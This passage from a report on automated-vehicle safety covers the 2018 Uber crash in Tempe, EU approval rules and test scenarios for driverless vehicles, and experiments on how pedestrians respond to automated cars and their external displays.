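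Combining separate results for the software and the operator can also make the risk look far too small. Suppose the software misjudges one in 1,000 pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and operators on a test track miss one dummy in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen once in 100,000 crossings. But if operators on real shifts look down a third of the time, as Vasquez did, the software could fail while the operator is looking down about once in 3,000 crossings. Some of those glances would be short enough for the operator to recover, so the true figure would lie between the two.

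The failures are also linked. If engineers improve the software, operators see fewer mistakes and may watch less, which cancels some of the benefit. A joint test therefore needs to check whether the car is safe when its operator behaves as operators do after weeks of uneventful driving. A reasonable pass condition would require the car either to avoid the pedestrian without help or to warn the operator early enough for nearly all operators to respond safely.

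### What followed

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as KQED reported. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The criminal outcome fits the NTSB's probable cause but does little to address the contributing factors, most of which were outside her control.

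Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) and with two people in each car. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. In 2020 Uber announced that it was selling the division to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, for $4 billion (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*).

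A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. At Tempe, a chime after 3 seconds would have left Vasquez about 3 seconds to look up and brake, while a chime after 5 seconds would have sounded just as she looked up anyway. However, her longer glances away earlier in the trip could have triggered an alert to a supervisor before the car reached Herzberg.

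Changes to the rules for other companies varied by state. In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance that called for either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator when testing above 25 mph. Arizona had added no requirements for cars with an operator on board by the time of the NTSB report in late 2019. The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require a safety assessment from every company testing on public roads and judge whether the company's safeguards, including its monitoring of operators, were adequate. At that time, 16 companies had voluntarily submitted an assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

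### Test operators and Level 3 customers

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, classifies the Uber car as Level 3. The NTSB says it was intended to be Level 4, which fits the SAE standard better because the standard assigns levels by intended design, even if a prototype still needs supervision. The article also questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road, which would have given her several seconds to react.

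A Level 3 customer has no such job, and her car must keep driving safely while she responds to a request to take over. The test operator is more like a Level 2 driver, who has to catch mistakes that the system doesn't report. But the operator has training, limited shifts and an employer who can check the camera, and a carmaker can't impose these on its customers. If operators still stop watching, ordinary Level 2 drivers are unlikely to do much better over months of use.

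The Level 3 customer does resemble Vasquez if the car fails without detecting that anything is wrong. The car would issue no request to intervene, and the customer would be looking at a screen, as the law allows. Approval tests for Level 3 cars should therefore include hazards that the software may misclassify, with a person in the driving seat who does nothing.

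## European approval tests with pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic

A fully automated vehicle has no operator who could catch a mistake like the one at Tempe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's rules for approving such vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Some of these vehicles have a driver's seat, but a person and the system can exchange control only when the vehicle is standing still. Nobody on board therefore has to respond to a request to intervene, although passengers must have a way to make the vehicle stop.

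To gain approval, a manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, which means no more risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The evidence includes documents, an audit of the company's safety management, simulations and physical tests. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, many of which involve people outside the vehicle.

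### What changed in March 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules, mainly for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year in the EU. The European Commission considers self-parking cars ready for unlimited production and is lifting the limit for them first.

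The amendment adds an annex of parking requirements and tests, with a top speed of 30 km/h. It also updates some definitions, replaces a diagram of distances at junctions, and extends the manufacturer's oversight of its suppliers to other organisations that help develop or run the system. The speeds and formulas for ordinary traffic have not changed since 2022.

The new parking rule is stricter than the rules for the street. A self-parking car must avoid hitting anyone or anything that crosses, enters or is already in its path. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs nearly 6 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly, and a child can step out from between parked cars much closer than that. At 10 km/h, it needs only about 65 centimetres. A manufacturer can therefore meet the rule only by making the car drive very slowly wherever somebody could be hidden.

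Testers place the "smallest relevant object" around the parked car, beyond bends, and at the top and bottom of ramps. The manufacturer specifies this object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and respond to. If a manufacturer specified a standing five-year-old, the listed tests would not check whether the car stops for a crawling toddler. In that case, the authority should use its power to request additional scenarios.

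### The scenarios for ordinary traffic

The main requirements for encounters with other road users are as follows.

| Situation | Other road user's movement | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unobstructed pedestrian crosses | Up to 5 km/h across the vehicle's path | No collision at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Unobstructed cyclist crosses | Up to 15 km/h across the vehicle's path | No collision at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h |
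| Obstructed pedestrian or cyclist crosses | No speed given | Vehicle slows by at least 20 km/h before impact |
| Another road user cuts in | More than 30 cm into the vehicle's lane | No collision if the time to collision is above a threshold |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | Up to full braking | No collision, unless another vehicle has just cut in |
| Vehicle turns or crosses at a junction | Traffic with right of way approaches | Enough time for that traffic to react in 1.5 s and brake at no more than 3 m/s² |

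The conditions for crossing pedestrians and cyclists apply during every manoeuvre, including turns. If a pedestrian or cyclist exceeds the speed given in the table and a collision becomes unavoidable, the system may try to reduce the harm instead. A manufacturer may use different values if it documents its reasons, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports its assumptions with data from vehicles in service.

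In the minimum track tests, a pedestrian dummy stands in the lane, crosses it at 5 km/h, walks along it in either direction, or swerves within it. A cyclist dummy travels at 15 km/h, either crossing the lane or riding ahead of the vehicle. In another test, the vehicle turns right across the path of a cyclist going straight on. There is also a test in which a lead vehicle blocks the view of a stationary pedestrian dummy, then swerves away at the last moment. Testers leave out any scenario outside the vehicle's operational design domain.

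One test checks that the vehicle does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Uber had delayed its emergency braking because of false alarms, and this test discourages manufacturers from making the vehicle brake for everything.

UN Regulation 157 has a narrower pedestrian requirement because it covers a system that operates only on roads where pedestrians are prohibited. The original version, which took effect in 2021, also concerns an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. It specifies an impact point within 20 centimetres of the car's centre line. The EU rule for streets has no such limit and also covers cyclists and people who were hidden from view. For motorways, the EU rule adopts the UN scenarios.

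Neither set of figures covers a pedestrian crossing a rural road in front of a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h. The general requirement to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions still applies, but the rules specify no crossing speed for this case.

### A pedestrian 3 metres from the car's path

A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h who comes into view 3 metres from the path of an automated car will reach that path in 2.16 seconds. If the car would arrive at the same moment, the time it has to detect the pedestrian and react depends on its speed.

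| Car's speed | Distance to the meeting point | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Time left to detect and react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 36 m | 23 m | 0.77 s |
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 16 m | 1.00 s |
| 30 km/h | 18 m | 6 m | 1.47 s |

These figures assume full braking from the first instant. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach full force, the car has about 0.15 seconds less to react, which leaves roughly 0.6 seconds at 60 km/h. A fast computer can react in that time, but not if its software keeps reclassifying what it has detected, as Uber's did.

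A cyclist at 15 km/h covers the same 3 metres in 0.72 seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels 12 metres in that time and cannot stop within that distance. To have 36 metres in which to stop, the car must detect the cyclist 9 metres from its path.

The pedestrian test result depends heavily on whether the authority counts the pedestrian as obstructed. If the pedestrian is unobstructed, the car must avoid the collision. If the pedestrian is obstructed, the car only has to slow from 60 to 40 km/h, which takes about 13 metres of full braking. A system that took nearly 1.4 seconds to react would meet this condition and hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h. The regulation's list of definitions includes neither "obstructed" nor "unobstructed", so an authority has to decide how long someone must be in view before the stricter condition applies.

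The same condition would change the result for the parked van described earlier. The car slowed by 21 km/h, from 50 km/h to about 29 km/h, before hitting the pedestrian, so it would pass.

The condition is weaker because no vehicle can avoid everyone who runs out from behind an obstacle. But the car can usually choose its speed as it approaches the obstacle. The regulation does require "anticipatory behaviour" around vulnerable road users, including obstructed ones, and a car that passed the van too fast could fail on that ground. However, this requirement has no numerical threshold, unlike the speed reduction of 20 km/h, and a tester can more easily defend a result based on a number.

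### When a car must avoid someone who cuts in

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h and a cyclist ahead, riding at 14 km/h, moves into its lane to pass a parked lorry. The car is closing on the cyclist at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. The regulation requires it to avoid a collision if the time to collision is above this threshold:

**threshold = closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.25 s**

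The first part comes from the braking distance. A car that loses a closing speed *v* at a steady deceleration *b* uses up a gap of *v*²/2*b*. Dividing that gap by *v* gives a time of *v*/2*b*, and the regulation assumes that *b* is 6 m/s². The remaining quarter of a second is the 0.1 seconds the car takes to start braking plus half of the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force.

At 10 metres per second, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.25 = 1.08 seconds, or a gap of 10.8 metres. The car must therefore avoid a collision if the cyclist moves in 12 metres ahead. If the gap is 9 metres, the formula does not require this, but the car must still try to limit the harm.

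UN Regulation 157 uses the same formula with 0.35 seconds instead of 0.25. Its threshold at this closing speed is 1.18 seconds, so the duty to avoid a collision begins at a gap of 11.8 metres. The EU rule is therefore stricter by one metre in this example.

Timing starts when the other road user is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The formula applies only if that road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so it may not cover a cyclist who suddenly emerges from behind a lorry. The requirement applies in all environmental conditions, and the assumed deceleration of 6 m/s² is harder to achieve on a wet road than on a dry one.

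For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, the European Commission assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, because passengers could fall. The threshold at 10 metres per second then rises to about 2.2 seconds, or 22 metres. But the assumed braking for pedestrians and cyclists stays at 6 m/s², so a bus may have to brake hard enough to risk its passengers falling in order to avoid killing someone in the road. This is consistent with another clause of the regulation, which says the system may not protect the lives of people outside the vehicle less than the lives of those inside.

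### The careful and competent driver

A formula of this kind assumes a standard of driving, which regulators often describe as that of a "careful and competent" human driver (in the UN text, "competent and careful"). Under this standard, an automated car should avoid any collision that such a driver could avoid, so a tester needs to know how quickly the imaginary driver reacts.

UN Regulation 157 contains two computer models of this driver as guidance. In the simpler one, the driver notices a vehicle cutting in once it has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the model driver avoids the collision in a simulated cut-in, the automated car should too.

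At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this driver needs about 2.1 seconds, or 21 metres, from the moment the drift becomes noticeable. The automated car in the EU formula needs about 1.8 seconds, including the 0.72 seconds for which the other road user must be visible. The comparison is rough because the two times are measured from slightly different starting points, but it suggests that the EU rule requires the car to do a little better than the model driver, who brakes harder but reacts later.

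The simpler model either does nothing or brakes fully, while a good driver often eases off the accelerator when the car alongside starts to drift. The second model allows for this by braking gently as the danger grows. Neither is an established description of real drivers. Researchers ran both models through 38 near-collisions from ordinary traffic in which a vehicle had cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had avoided a collision. A standard based on that model would allow some collisions that ordinary people avoid.

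The models also cover only other vehicles, which cut in, pull out or brake. For pedestrians, the EU regulation contains the crossing speeds above and a general instruction to manufacturers to take account of data on carefully and competently driven vehicles when setting their own safety targets. But careful drivers protect pedestrians partly by slowing down outside a school before any child appears, and a model of reaction times leaves that out.

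In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020), who worked on a British scenario database intended for approval tests, raise a more basic objection to comparing an automated vehicle with a reference driver. The regulator would have to build and verify its own driving program, and if every vehicle had to match that program in every scenario, manufacturers might have to copy its decisions. A car that was much safer overall could fail because it handled one unusual cut-in slightly worse.

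The EU regulation requires a manufacturer to show that the vehicle does not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Comparing risk in each scenario makes approval harder, but it prevents a manufacturer from offsetting extra pedestrian deaths with fewer motorway crashes. This is a strong reason to keep the requirement, because it protects people who never chose to share the road with the vehicle.

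### Dummies on moving platforms

The dummies that testers move across the track on low platforms follow the international standard ISO 19206, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues note. These tests do not need a driving robot because an automated vehicle drives itself.

For the pedestrian crossing above, the platform must bring the dummy to a point 3 metres from the car's path when the car is 36 metres away. If the platform is a tenth of a second late, the dummy is 14 centimetres out of position and the car has moved another 1.7 metres. Accurate timing therefore matters more than positioning the dummy to the centimetre, and testers need to record when the dummy moved as well as where it was.

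The vehicle may slow down before the dummy appears, which changes the point where they would meet. A tester could reschedule the dummy so that it still arrives in front of the car, which tests emergency braking, or keep the original timing, which gives the car credit for anticipation. Both methods are useful, but a test report needs to state which one the testers used, because a car that always slows down early would rarely need emergency braking under the original timing.

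The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target position, road curvature and other values, and records them so that someone else can repeat the test. Any replacement for a real road user must have the characteristics relevant to the vehicle's sensors. For guidance on the crossing tests, testers may use European Commission requirements together with scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

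### Tuning a system to the test

Euro NCAP publishes its test procedures in advance, and manufacturers design for them. This is mostly good, because it brings emergency braking into cars sooner. The drawback is that a manufacturer may tune its system to the standard dummies.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues, several of whom work for the Commission's science service, describe a partial remedy in how the newer rules are written. Older vehicle regulations required vehicles to pass only under a few set test conditions. The EU regulation instead sets requirements for a range of conditions, so the manufacturer is responsible for every pedestrian within that range, not only for the test dummy. National authorities and the Commission can later test production vehicles against the same requirements.

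Retesting is an effective deterrent if the authority varies the tests. If it buys a production car and moves the standard dummy across the track again, it may learn only that the factory built the car as designed. It would learn more from dummies in dark coats, wheelchairs or carnival costumes, provided it can show that they look realistic to radar and laser sensors as well as to cameras. If a dummy reflects radar differently from a human body, a good system could fail the test or a bad one could pass.

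The 2026 parking tests already include some variation. Testers must place objects with uniform surfaces, weak contrast or unusual reflections at random in the vehicle's path. A similar street test with people-shaped targets would make it harder to tune vehicles just to pass.

### Dummies that do not react

A dummy keeps walking at its programmed speed as a car approaches, whereas a real pedestrian may stop, run, step back or wave the car on. A car that creeps towards a dummy and stops 20 centimetres away has avoided a collision, but a person in its place might have jumped backwards into a cyclist.

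A dummy that walks steadily is also unusually easy to predict. Software that assumes everyone will keep the same speed and direction would do well in most crossing tests. The swerving pedestrian in the track tests makes this assumption less safe, but even that pedestrian follows a script and does not react to the car.

The main argument for scripted dummies is that they make results comparable. If a dummy hesitated differently each time, a tester could not tell whether the car or the dummy had caused a near miss. Programmers could give a dummy a limited set of reactions, such as stopping if the car is still moving at more than 15 km/h when it is 10 metres away. To choose realistic rules, they would need experiments on how people decide to cross.

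The approval programme also includes some tests around real people. On public roads, testers must check how the vehicle behaves at pedestrian and cycle crossings, with and without people nearby, and how it responds to traffic signals or an officer's order to stop. These tests must not put anyone at risk, so they are largely limited to ordinary encounters.

### Avoiding a collision without being considerate

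Tests under the EU regulation must confirm that an automated vehicle does not disrupt traffic or behave unpredictably, and that it cooperates reasonably near vulnerable road users. These requirements matter because a car can avoid every collision and still brake so late that pedestrians never trust it to stop, or block a junction whenever it is uncertain. When turning across the road at a junction, the vehicle must leave a driver with right of way enough time to react and stop, which is about 3.8 seconds at 50 km/h under the regulation's assumptions.

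No comparable figure exists for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, but Myers and Saigol offer a way to set one. They separate rules that a vehicle must always obey from behaviour that is acceptable occasionally but not often. The first group includes the rule against causing a collision when everyone else has behaved reasonably, and a vehicle that breaks it once fails. The second includes inconsiderate behaviour and small safety margins. The tester scores the severity of each instance and compares their frequency with a limit set by the regulator.

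For example, suppose an automated taxi meets a waiting pedestrian five times an hour, and a regulator allows it to startle a pedestrian into stepping back once every 200 hours. The limit is then one such event per 1,000 encounters. To be 95% confident that the taxi meets it, a tester would need about 3,000 encounters without a single event. That is too many for a test track but easy in simulation, as long as simulated pedestrians are startled by the same things as real ones.

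Under Myers and Saigol's method, a single test can prove that a vehicle has failed but not that it drives acceptably, which makes simple certification difficult. The Commission suggests that a manufacturer could aim for no more than one death in 10 million hours of operation, but no feasible number of tests with dummies could prove that a vehicle meets this target.

### The French scenario list

The French transport ministry's land transport directorate (DGITM) has tried to broaden the scenarios. Its *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) counts about ten essential scenarios in the EU regulation and argues that scenario lists should cover more than collisions between two vehicles. At a seminar in September 2024, French officials and technical organisations drew up lists of functional scenarios that went beyond existing ones.

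Some scenarios cover caution in crowded streets or poor visibility. Others cover what DGITM calls "respectful anticipation", such as slowing down to let a pedestrian cross. A further group covers secondary accidents, in which the vehicle avoids one person but endangers another. Testing for these requires two dummies, because a car that swerves around a pedestrian into a cyclist would pass a test with only one.

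DGITM draws on the general principles of the French highway code, including "do not be surprised and do not surprise others". This principle covers many more situations than a rule about stop signs, but it is harder to score. A tester could ask pedestrians whether the car surprised them, or measure how abruptly they changed pace. Either method would make the score depend less on the tester's own opinion.

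The lists have no regulatory force. An authority would use them to find gaps in a manufacturer's analysis. If a vehicle is meant to operate near schools and its manufacturer has never considered a child running after a ball, the authority has good reason to doubt the rest of the analysis. DGITM does not want passing the listed scenarios to count as proof of safety, because the regulator would then become responsible for choosing the right scenarios, and manufacturers could stop looking for others.

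Within each group of scenarios, the manufacturer would identify the most severe cases and show that the vehicle handles them safely. Testers could then pick specific values at random, which would make it harder to tune the vehicle to known tests. The approach assumes that a vehicle able to handle the hardest case will also handle easier ones. That assumption is safer for braking than for recognition software, which may detect a pedestrian in heavy rain but miss one in bright sunshine whose coat matches the wall behind. Random tests therefore need to include apparently easy cases as well as extreme ones.

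## Crossing experiments with pedestrians

Pedestrians, unlike test dummies, can misread an automated car. They may step out too early, wait for a car that has already stopped for them, or obey a signal meant for somebody else. Researchers therefore run experiments in which people encounter an automated car, on a real street or in virtual reality, and decide when to cross.

### How people decide to cross

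Pedestrians decide whether to cross mainly from a vehicle's speed, distance and rolling motion, according to earlier research cited in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026). A person walking at 5 km/h needs about 2.5 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane. In that time, a car travels 21 metres at 30 km/h and 35 metres at 50 km/h, so a gap that is safe in front of the slower car can be too short in front of the faster one.

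Braking makes a pedestrian's judgement harder. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *eHMI for All* that a car that begins to slow down may be yielding, approaching cautiously or unsure what to do. The pedestrian can tell these apart only by watching for longer or from another signal.

Researchers measure the decision in several ways.

| Measure | Usual definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
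| Crossing start time | Time from seeing the car to deciding to cross | It is zero for someone who sets off without looking |
| Accepted gap | Distance or time between the car and the pedestrian when the pedestrian decides to cross | It depends on how the car was braking |
| Hesitation | Pauses and slow steps around the decision, for example the number of strides in 4 seconds | A careful look and a moment of confusion can produce the same pause |
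| Reported trust | A rating, often from 1 to 7, after each crossing | People may not act on it |

Researchers can't see when a pedestrian decides to cross, so they have to use a visible action instead. They can record when a waiting pedestrian starts to move or a slowing one speeds up again, or they can record when the pedestrian enters the car's lane. Lane entry is easier to identify on video but happens later, so gaps measured in these two ways are not comparable.

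### A field study at a Spanish crosswalk

A team at the University of Alcalá, near Madrid, used the second method in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2023). The team included Fernández Llorca, who also co-wrote the European studies on trustworthy vehicles. The car drove itself and participants crossed in front of it, whereas many earlier field experiments had used a hidden human driver or had not let people walk in front of the car.

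The 32 participants (18 men and 14 women, average age about 40) were university staff, friends, relatives and others. They took part in pairs. One crossed the road while the other rode in the passenger seat, and then they swapped. A backup driver sat behind a lowered sun visor, and a supervisor in the back seat monitored the system. Participants knew that both were there and that neither would intervene in normal operation.

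The car approached the crosswalk at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 or 20 metres before its stopping point. The early braking was gentle, at 0.86 m/s², and the late braking was twice as strong. In half of the runs, a strip of lights on the front bumper showed red while the car was cruising and green once it began to slow down, and a screen inside announced "pedestrian detected" and showed the person in a red box. Both displays were off in the other half. Each participant experienced all four combinations of braking and display in each role, in random order.

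The participant stood with their back to the road and turned round when staff signalled. Before the four runs, the car drove past once without stopping, so that participants would not assume it always yielded. It stopped in all four runs, whatever the participant did, but nobody told participants this.

After each run, pedestrians rated their confidence that the car would stop for them, and passengers rated their confidence in the car. The table shows how many chose one of the top two answers, "a lot" or "total".

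| Braking | Displays | Confident pedestrians | Confident passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Off | 15 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
| Early | On | 26 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Late | Off | 10 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Late | On | 17 of 32 | 16 of 32 |

The external display made pedestrians significantly more confident whether the car braked early or late. The screen inside helped passengers significantly only when the car braked late, perhaps because they had little to worry about when it braked early.

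The pedestrians' behaviour did not fully match their ratings. When the car braked early, they entered the lane while it was further away if the display was on. When it braked late, the display did not significantly change that distance, although people said it made them more confident. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the car's movement affects pedestrians more than its lights do when they sense a risk. A tester who relied on the questionnaire alone would have overestimated the display's effect on crossing when the car braked late.

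People also crossed with the car further away when it braked early than when it braked late, but this is partly because an early-braking car travels less far in the same time. If two people each enter the lane 3 seconds after the car passes the 40-metre point, the early-braking car is about 19 metres from its stopping point and the late-braking car about 15. Comparing the display on and off avoids this problem because the car moved the same way in both cases.

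The display may also have made some crossings more dangerous. When the car braked late, people entered the lane at a significantly shorter time to collision if the display was on. Some may have stepped in front of a car that was still moving because they saw the green light. The paper's discussion does not address this result, which may be due to chance, since the team made dozens of comparisons. Time to collision also assumes that the car keeps its speed, so it overstates the danger from a car that is already braking.

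The late braking, which the paper calls "aggressive", was much gentler than an emergency stop. At 1.73 m/s², it was less than a third of the 6 m/s² assumed in the EU rules for a car that has to avoid a collision. With the displays off, 21 of the 32 pedestrians rated it "adequate" and the other 11 "somewhat aggressive". Of the passengers, who could feel the braking, 24 rated it somewhat or quite aggressive. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a car that yields a little late, but provides little evidence of how they would respond to one that nearly fails to stop.

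Two pedestrians reported not noticing the lights in one of the runs with the lights on, and one reported that the lights had "somewhat" improved their confidence in a run with the lights off.

By the end, 24 of the 32 participants felt more confident about meeting an automated car as a pedestrian, and one felt less confident. Greater confidence is a natural response to a car that has just yielded four times in a row, but whether it is justified depends on how the next automated car behaves, which participants could not learn from this experiment.

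### The same crosswalk in virtual reality

Virtual reality would let researchers safely study children and riskier encounters, provided people cross a virtual road as they would a real one. The Alcalá group tested this by building a copy of its crosswalk in a driving simulator, with the same road dimensions and a model of the same car. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) report the comparison in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*.

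Eighteen people, aged 24 to 62, crossed in both settings. In the virtual setting, they wore a headset and motion sensors and walked in an 8 by 3 metre space. The speeds and braking were almost the same as in the earlier study. The lights changed from red to green when the car had covered 30% of its braking distance.

Several results were the same in both settings. People accepted a larger gap when the car braked early, and an even larger one when the display was also on. The display also made them feel safer, look at the car for less time and walk faster.

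The two settings differed mainly when the display was off. People in virtual reality then let the car come closer before deciding to cross, and felt less safe. With the display on, the gaps were much more similar. Whether the display was on or off, people in virtual reality watched the car for longer while crossing and walked slightly more slowly.

The relative importance of early braking and the display also differed between the two settings. On the real street, early braking without a display led to larger gaps than late braking with one. In virtual reality there was no such difference, and people felt safer with the display and late braking than with early braking alone. With late braking, the display increased the gap only in virtual reality.

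These differences affect how much a virtual test of a display can prove. If people in a headset are unusually cautious when the car shows no signal, a signal can help them more, so its benefit looks larger than it would be on the street. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest making the virtual lights no more conspicuous than the real ones and letting people practice crossing first. Half of their participants had never worn a headset, and the picture refreshed only 15 to 20 times a second, so better equipment and more practice might narrow the gap. With 18 people and one sunny crosswalk, the study can show that the gap exists, but not how large it is elsewhere.

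### The dispute over external displays

Supporters of external displays argue that driverless cars lack the driver's nod or wave that pedestrians are used to. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) found that without a display, people took longer to recognise that an automated car was yielding and felt less secure. In the survey reported in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), about 80% of respondents said they felt safer when the car had a display, and 88% would prefer future cars to have one. However, about 15% felt less safe, and a regulator could not ignore this if it made them hesitate in the road.

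Colley and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence for displays. In a virtual-reality experiment, 40 people each took the roles of a pedestrian, a cyclist and the driver of an ordinary car. In half of the 18 runs, a band of light around the automated car pulsed when the car was going to yield, though nobody told the participants what the light meant.

Participants had to work out for themselves what the light meant, but their ratings improved substantially when it was on. Averaged over the three roles, trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 on a five-point scale, perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, and mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8 on a scale from 1 to 20.

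The evidence for faster crossing is weaker. With the light, drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer. The light had no significant effect on when pedestrians entered the road or how long they took overall. Their times had standard deviations of 7 to 9 seconds, so the experiment could easily have missed a saving of one second. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* reports that earlier research found a saving of roughly a second, and suggests that this may not be worth the cost of the equipment.

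Critics reply that a display would add little. Pedestrians and drivers seldom need explicit signals in ordinary traffic, as Colley and colleagues accept. They studied a yielding car because a car's movement is most ambiguous when it yields. That is a sensible place to look for a benefit, but it is only one situation, so their results don't show how useful a display would be over a whole day's walking.

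A more serious objection is that a car's display applies only to that car. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, another virtual-reality experiment. Forty-five people aged 20 to 28 crossed a street with two lanes of automated cars approaching at 14.4 km/h, 4 seconds apart. In each of the 18 runs, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. The cars had no display, a display that described what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or one that instructed the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop").

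When cars in both lanes had displays, people had more to process and were more easily distracted. Some were misled, mostly by a car yielding in one lane when they needed to watch the other. Displays that described the car took more attention than displays that gave instructions, but instructions misled more people. "Walk" is quick to read, but a pedestrian may think it applies to the whole road, even though the car displaying it can't control the next lane.

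Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent less time than normal both looking at the cars in the dangerous lane and waiting for them, where normal means without a misleading display. They recorded this in 22.5% of cases for one of the two situations they studied, in which a car in the first lane invites people to cross but the cars in the second lane don't stop. That is about 180 crossings if the percentage refers to all 810 runs, or about 60 if it refers only to the 270 runs in which this could happen. Either number would be a concern on a real street, but the study was measuring short looks and waits here rather than collisions, and some of these people may have judged the gap quickly and correctly.

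The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In Colley and colleagues' pedestrian runs, the automated car in the near lane yielded while ordinary cars in the far lane kept moving. The hazard was the same, but they mainly asked how people felt about the encounter, while Ye and colleagues examined where people directed their attention. A display could easily make people feel safer and also make them look less carefully at the next lane. The Alcalá comparison weakens both sets of results a little, because people seem to give displays more weight in virtual reality than on a real street.

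When several pedestrians are present, someone on the opposite kerb may think a green light is meant for them. People also copy one another, so a test with a lone participant can't show whether a display would hold someone back when everyone else has started to walk. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) describes a virtual-reality test designed to examine this group influence. The participant waits among virtual pedestrians who either start crossing when the car is 25 metres away and has not begun to brake, or wait until it has been stopped for one second.

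Critics also worry about over-trust. The field study and the experiment by Colley and colleagues could not reveal it because, as in the Uppsala study of drivers, the car always behaved as it should. A better test would include a few virtual runs in which the light signals that the car is yielding but the car keeps going. The important result would be how the share of people who notice in time that the car isn't stopping differs with and without the light.

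Displays that rely on light also exclude blind people. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with visual impairments preferred clear spoken messages. Blind pedestrians can't rely on a car's movement either, though some critics say it is enough, because they can't see the car slow down and an electric car makes little noise at low speed. Researchers also tend to leave blind people out of their tests. Colley and colleagues, for example, admitted only people with normal or corrected vision and a driving licence.

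This evidence provides reasonable support for a display that describes what its own car is doing, provided that the car also brakes early. The support for a display that tells people to walk is much weaker. In a safety test, a display should not make up for later braking.

### When each side reacts to the other

In most of these experiments, only the pedestrian could adjust their behaviour. The Alcalá car, for example, braked at a fixed distance even if the person stayed on the kerb. In tests with a dummy, only the car can adjust. In real encounters, the car and the pedestrian often adjust to each other.

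Suppose an automated taxi approaches a woman at the kerb. It predicts that she may cross, so it slows down. She notices but isn't sure it will stop, so she waits. Because she is standing still, the taxi predicts that she will let it pass and speeds up again. By now she has decided that it was slowing down for her, and she steps out. The taxi has to brake hard, although both had acted cautiously.

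The taxi would have stopped for a dummy programmed to keep walking and driven past one programmed to wait on the kerb. It would have passed both tests, because the problem arises only when the pedestrian's hesitation changes the taxi's plan and the new plan then changes hers.

| Set-up | Can the pedestrian react? | Can the car react? |
|---|---|---|
| Track test with a scripted dummy | No | Yes |
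| Crossing experiment with a scripted car | Yes | No |
| Simulation with a model of a pedestrian | Only as the model allows | Yes |
| Real person and working automated car, linked in real time | Yes | Yes |

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, argue that software designed to interact with people can only be tested properly with real people. An interaction-aware controller predicts how a person will respond to each move the vehicle could make, and uses those predictions to choose a move. Developers usually test such software against recorded human movements, which can't respond to the vehicle, or against a computer model of a person. The common models are known to misrepresent how people drive, and a model can't show whether a person would feel unsafe. Most research on pedestrians uses real people,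 but the vehicles are pre-recorded and can't respond to them.

Their framework divides an interaction into four domains. They tried it out on drivers merging onto a motorway, so the pedestrian measures in the last column are only suggestions.

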